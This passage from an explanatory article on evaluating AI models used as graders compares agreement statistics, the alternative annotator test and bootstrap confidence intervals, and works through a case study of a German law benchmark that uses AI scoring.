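| Kendall's tau-c | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.53 | Compressed |
| acc_eq | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 | Lenient |
| Signed bias | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.75 | Compressed |
| MAE | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 | One-blunder |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.12 | Lenient |
| Within one point | 100% | 50% | 87.5% | Lenient |
| Plain kappa | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.85 | One-blunder |
| Linear kappa | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.68 | One-blunder |
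| QWK | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Lenient |
| Kappa at a pass mark of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Compressed |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 | Lenient |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 | Lenient |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Lenient |
| Within-task Pearson | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54 | Lenient |
| System-level Pearson | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 | Lenient |
| PRMSE | 0.68 | 0.44 | −0.20 | Lenient |

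The lenient overseer leads on 13 of the 19 rows, although it never gives the expert's grade. Of the other two, the compressed overseer does better on 11 rows and the one-blunder overseer on 8. The intended use of the scores is a better guide for choosing among overseers than the number of rows each one wins, because many of the rows measure nearly the same thing.

### Four uses

| Use | Main statistic | Companion | Level |
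|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers to the same task | acc_eq | Points lost by taking the overseer's first choice | Pairs of answers within each task |
| Ranking systems | Soft pairwise accuracy | Signed bias for each system | System averages over the same tasks |
| Issuing a grade that stands | MAE, or kappa at the pass mark | Share of large errors, or the two pass rates | Single answers |
| Replacing one expert | Advantage probability (explained below) | MAE for each expert grade | Single answers, holding out one expert at a time |

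**Ranking answers.** Picking the best of several answers to a task requires the right order within that task. As before, suppose proofs 1, 3, 5 and 7 answer one problem and the other four answer another. Within problems, acc_eq is 1.00 for the lenient overseer, 0.67 for the compressed one and 0.75 for the one-blunder one. Keeping each overseer's top-scored proof for each problem, with ties broken at random, loses an average of 0, 0.75 and 0.5 expert points per problem, respectively. The one-blunder overseer is therefore more useful here than the compressed one, even though its within-task Pearson correlation is much lower.

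Points lost are worth reporting because acc_eq doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Suppose the one-blunder overseer had scored proof 8 correctly but given proof 2, which deserves a 1, a 7. Its within-problem acc_eq and its MAE would both still be 0.75. But it would pick a nearly worthless proof for the second problem, and the average loss would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

**Ranking systems.** For the four invented systems, the lenient overseer orders all six pairs correctly. The one-blunder overseer gets five right, and the compressed overseer gets four right and ties the other two. The signed bias for each system shows that the one-blunder overseer makes its error because it underrates system D by three points and the others not at all.

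**Issuing a grade.** If nobody adjusts the overseer's grade, any offset remains in the final grade. Correlation ignores offsets, so it is the wrong statistic here. MAE has the advantage of being in points, but it favors the one-blunder overseer, who fails one of the two best proofs. That overseer is off by three points or more on 12.5 percent of proofs, while the other two never are. If only passing matters, kappa should be computed at the real pass mark, since the compressed overseer's kappa of 1.00 applies only to a pass mark of 4.

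**Replacing one expert.** None of the statistics in the first table can show whether an overseer could replace an expert, because that also depends on how well the experts agree with one another.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed a test for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It needs at least three experts and a suggested 50 to 100 answers.

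1. Leave out one expert. For each answer, measure how far the overseer's score and that expert's grade are from the remaining experts' grades. For numerical grades, the distance is the root mean squared difference.
2. Compute the overseer's advantage probability, the share of answers on which it is at least as close as the expert. Compute the expert's advantage probability in the same way. An exact tie counts for both.
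3. Test whether the overseer's probability is greater than the expert's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human grading and is usually 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test is a paired t-test, or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with fewer than 30 answers.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct the p-values for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.
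5. The winning rate is the share of experts against whom the result is still significant. The overseer passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose three experts give an answer 4, 5 and 7, and the overseer gives it 5. The overseer wins against the expert who gave 7 because its root-mean-square distance from the other two grades is 0.71 points, while the expert's is 2.55. It also wins against the expert who gave 4, with a distance of 1.41 to the expert's 2.24, and it ties with the expert who gave 5.

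The allowance, ε, makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. If ε is 0.2 and there are no ties, an overseer that is closer than the expert on just over 40 percent of answers can pass, given enough data. A larger allowance makes passing easier, although Nagl and colleagues describe 0.2 as stricter than 0.15.

An overseer can also pass without recognizing any bad answers. Suppose three experts all give 90 answers a 6 and the other 10 a 1, and the overseer gives every answer a 6. Its advantage probability is 0.90 against each expert, and each expert's is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than 0.2, so the overseer beats all three experts. Reporting MAE separately for each expert grade exposes this failure, because the overseer's MAE is zero on the good answers and five points on the bad ones. Calderon and colleagues also offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced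 grades.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Without example answers in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5. Most models passed on four other datasets. On SummEval's individual criteria, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency, so passing on one criterion doesn't show that an overseer can be trusted on another.

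To compare overseers, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging the advantage probability over the experts. The winning rate is too coarse, because with three experts it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It also tends to rise with the number of answers, since more data make a real advantage easier to detect. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports the average advantage probability instead of the winning rate, because each of its 288 raters judged only ten pairs of texts, too few for a meaningful test against any one rater.

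*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for a shared panel, so different people can label different items. It tests whether agreement within a mixed panel of people and an AI model is not meaningfully worse than within an all-human panel. In its experiments, the outcome depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Like the original test, it can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

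### A German law benchmark as a full case

BenGER, the benchmark by Nagl and colleagues, ranks 12 AI systems on German legal cases using scores from GPT-5.4-mini. To check this overseer, the researchers compared its scores with the mean of the three blind reviews of each of the 45 solutions described earlier. People wrote 30 of these solutions, some with AI help, and AI systems wrote the other 15.

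| Question | Statistic | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores rise and fall together? | Pearson | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Is the order right? | Spearman | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| How large are the errors? | MAE, out of 100 raw points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Are scores too high or too low overall? | Signed bias | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Do pass and fail verdicts match? | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.40 |
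| Could it replace a reviewer? | Winning rate, ε = 0.15 | 0.60 (pass) | 0.00 (fail) |
| How often is it at least as close as a reviewer? | Average advantage probability | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The researchers include Spearman because the benchmark ranks systems, and MAE because a correlation would miss a constant offset in the scores. Kappa measures agreement on which solutions reach the pass mark, the most important threshold in German law exams. If half the solutions passed, a kappa of 0.60 would mean that the overseer and the reviewers disagreed on one verdict in five, even if the overseer's scores had almost no average bias.

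The intraclass correlation measures agreement among the reviewers only. On solutions by people, it was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the mean of three. By the formula for the human-like ceiling, a grader as accurate as one reviewer should correlate with that mean at about 0.73. The overseer's correlation was 0.76, so it did about as well as one more reviewer would. On AI solutions, the reviewers agreed slightly better, which raises the expected correlation to 0.77, but the overseer reached only 0.64.

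Nagl and colleagues also argue that the overseer's errors are within the range of human disagreement, because the highest and lowest of the three reviews were 23.9 points apart on average. That gap isn't directly comparable with an average error, but if the reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, it implies that a grader as accurate as one reviewer would have an MAE of about 13 points. By this estimate, the overseer is slightly more accurate than one reviewer on human solutions and about as accurate on AI solutions.

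The failed replacement test on AI solutions is weak evidence too. Each reviewer had graded only about nine of them, so even an overseer as good as the reviewers would usually have failed. On the solutions by people, GPT-5.4-mini was closer than one reviewer on 57 percent of 14 solutions, which still didn't count as a win. The pass is just as uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the winning rate of 0.60 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call it a promising direction, not an established result.

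The choice of solutions is a larger problem than the choice of statistics. The correlation of 0.76 and the kappa of 0.60 in the abstract come from solutions by people, but the benchmark is mainly used to rank AI systems. Fifteen AI solutions are too few to compare the systems' average scores with human averages. Instead, the researchers had five other models score the same AI solutions and compared the resulting rankings.

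| Overseer | Signed bias on AI solutions | SD of errors | Spearman with GPT-5.4-mini's ranking | Pass rate | Pass rate without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.5 | 16.2 | – | 62% | 62% |
| Opus 4.7 | +1.4 | 11.0 | 0.97 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.8 | 17.0 | 0.94 | 59% | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +6.9 | 13.3 | 0.95 | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +16.7 | 13.5 | 0.92 | 88% | 58% |
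| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +18.2 | 8.4 | 0.92 | 74% | 46% |

All six overseers rank the systems in nearly the same order, but experts might rank them differently if the overseers share a bias. The pass rate depends more on the overseer, ranging from 58 to 88 percent. Subtracting each overseer's bias narrows that range from 30 to 16 percentage points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest bias and the most consistent errors. Its raw grades are far too generous to use uncorrected, but it may be the best of the six at telling good AI solutions from bad ones. Opus 4.7 has a small bias and more consistent errors than GPT-5.4-mini. These differences are tentative because there are only 15 solutions, but they show how the choice of overseer could depend on whether the benchmark's main result is a ranking or a pass rate.

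### When several grades are defensible

All the statistics in the BenGER table rely on one grade per solution from each reviewer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied tasks where a grader could reasonably give more than one rating. Graders usually have to choose just one, and people and AI models may choose differently even when they agree on which ratings are reasonable.

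Suppose experts grade 100 answers as "pass" or "fail", and both verdicts are defensible for 40 of them. The experts pass all 40. Overseer A fails all 40 and gives the only defensible verdict on each of the other 60. Overseer B passes all 40 but gets 10 of the other 60 wrong. Overseer A agrees with the experts on 60 percent of the answers and Overseer B on 90 percent, even though only B gave any indefensible verdicts. If the experts had instead marked every verdict they considered defensible, agreement would be 100 percent for A and 90 percent for B.

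Guerdan and colleagues compared two methods of selecting overseers, using nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. The standard method uses one chosen rating per grader, while the other uses all the ratings a grader considers reasonable. Overseers selected by the standard method performed up to 31 percent worse, though the typical gap was smaller. A poor choice of agreement measure can therefore lead researchers to deploy a worse overseer.

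For proofs, experts could record a range such as "2 to 6" when a gap in the argument is open to interpretation. The share of overseer scores within the range would then be a useful addition to MAE. This share also needs a baseline, because a score can easily fall within a wide range by chance.

### How researchers choose now

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on AI overseers and found that the choice of statistic mostly depends on the scoring scale. Papers with graded scores tend to report correlations, often several together, while papers with pass-or-fail or pairwise verdicts report accuracy, agreement, win rates, F1 or kappa. They classed 11 papers as mainly about graded scores, and in their brief entries on these they mention correlations for eight and a measure of error size for none. The papers differed in how they handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs, and almost never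 presented their handling as a deliberate choice.

The researchers propose a checklist of 11 practices:

1. Name the scale: pass or fail, pairwise preference, ordered grades, continuous scores, or labels that include "cannot assess."
2. For pass-or-fail verdicts, report at most one of Pearson, Spearman, tau-b, phi and MCC, which are all equal.
3. Report accuracy together with a statistic, such as kappa, that accounts for how common each verdict is.
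4. Report the counts of correct and incorrect passes and fails, or at least precision and recall.
5. If all verdicts on a criterion are the same, report the counts and mark the undefined statistics as not available.
6. With every figure, state the treatment of ties, "cannot assess" and invalid outputs.
7. Report how often each of these occurs.
8. When leaving out answers that a grader could not assess, report the share that remains.
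9. With three or more categories, state how much each kind of disagreement costs.
10. State whether the figure pools all verdicts, averages over criteria or uses one overall verdict per answer.
11. For a group of overseers, report one statistic for agreement among them and the verdict counts for each.

The checklist would make most published figures easier to interpret, but it doesn't cover how the scores will be used. A paper could follow it completely and still report a correlation for an overseer whose grades will be final. Most of the checklist's detailed advice concerns pass-or-fail verdicts, and Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that it assumes the human grades are reliable.

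### One headline number or several

Reporting a single headline number makes it harder to choose a flattering statistic after seeing the results. The first table has 19 rows, and the developer of any of the three invented overseers could find a row on which their overseer wins. Deciding whether to use an overseer also requires a threshold, which is hard to apply to seven statistics at once. Calderon and colleagues propose the average advantage probability as a common measure for categories, numerical scores and free text. On most of their datasets, it ranked the models much as accuracy or correlation did.

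SummEval was an exception, and it shows the risk of relying on one statistic. GPT-4o had the highest Pearson correlation with the human ratings (0.54) and an average advantage probability of 0.48. Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation (0.12) but the highest advantage probability (0.62). The researchers attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings. An overseer that usually gives the most common rating will often be close to the experts' ratings, even if it can hardly tell a good summary from a bad one.

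Reporting many statistics can mislead readers, who may take several correlations as independent confirmation. A sensible compromise is to choose the main statistic and a companion statistic before collecting the scores, base the decision on those two, and publish the paired scores so that others can compute the rest.

### Confidence intervals

Most agreement figures need a confidence interval, and the usual method is the bootstrap. It draws new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic each time. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results.

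Drawing single scores makes the interval too narrow when errors are correlated. If an overseer misunderstands one problem, it may misgrade every answer to it. Suppose ten systems each answer the same 20 tasks, and the overseer's errors on answers to the same task correlate at 0.2. For estimating the signed bias, the 200 answers are equivalent to only 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent answers. Drawing whole tasks, with all their answers, accounts for this correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch give the same advice for rubrics, where one mistake can affect several criteria for the same answer.

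In another part of their study, Nagl and colleagues show how the choice of what to resample affects the interval. According to GPT-5.4-mini's scores, people working with AI did 15.7 points better than people without it. The interval for this difference was 11.3 to 20.0 when the researchers resampled single solutions, 11.1 to 20.6 when they resampled whole tasks, and 9.6 to 22.4 when they resampled whole participants. They used the widest interval because solutions by the same person tend to be similar.

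The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling tasks shows how much the result might change with new tasks for the same systems. To support a claim that the overseer can also rank other systems, researchers need to resample systems, and the confidence interval will be wide if there are only a few. If both tasks and systems are samples, researchers should resample both. None of these methods works well with only a handful of tasks or systems.

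To compare two overseers, researchers should use the same answers and compute an interval for the difference:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement, keeping all answers to each task.
2. Compute the statistic for both overseers on these answers and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the differences.

Two overseers can differ clearly even if their separate intervals overlap. Suppose their MAEs are 1.0 and 1.2, each with a standard error of 0.1. If their errors were unrelated, the difference of 0.2 would be only 1.4 standard errors. But both overseers probably make larger errors on the same answers. If their MAEs correlate at 0.8 across repeated samples, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.063, and the difference is 3.2 standard errors.

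An AI overseer's scores can also change when it grades the same answers again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found low consistency between runs across several text-generation tasks. Resampling tasks from a single run doesn't show how much a new run would change the result, so the overseer needs to score at least part of the sample more than once.

### Refusals and unreadable scores

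A few missing scores can change a result. In BenGER, Opus 4.7 gave no readable score for two of the 30 solutions written by people. When Nagl and colleagues left those two out for every overseer, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate rose from 0.60 to 0.80, although none of its scores had changed. Comparing overseers only on the answers they all scored is fair, but it may exclude the hardest answers.

Human graders can also decline to grade an answer. *Don't ‘Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used the alternative annotator test with three graduate students, who could discard questions they felt unable to judge. The test left those questions out, so its result applies only to the questions the students kept.

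For pass-or-fail verdicts, the most that missing scores could matter is easy to calculate. If an overseer scores 90 of 100 answers and agrees with the experts on 85 percent of those, its agreement on all 100 would be between 76.5 and 86.5 percent, depending on the ten missing verdicts. If the overseer needs at least 80 percent agreement on all 100 to be useful, the 85 percent figure isn't enough to approve it.
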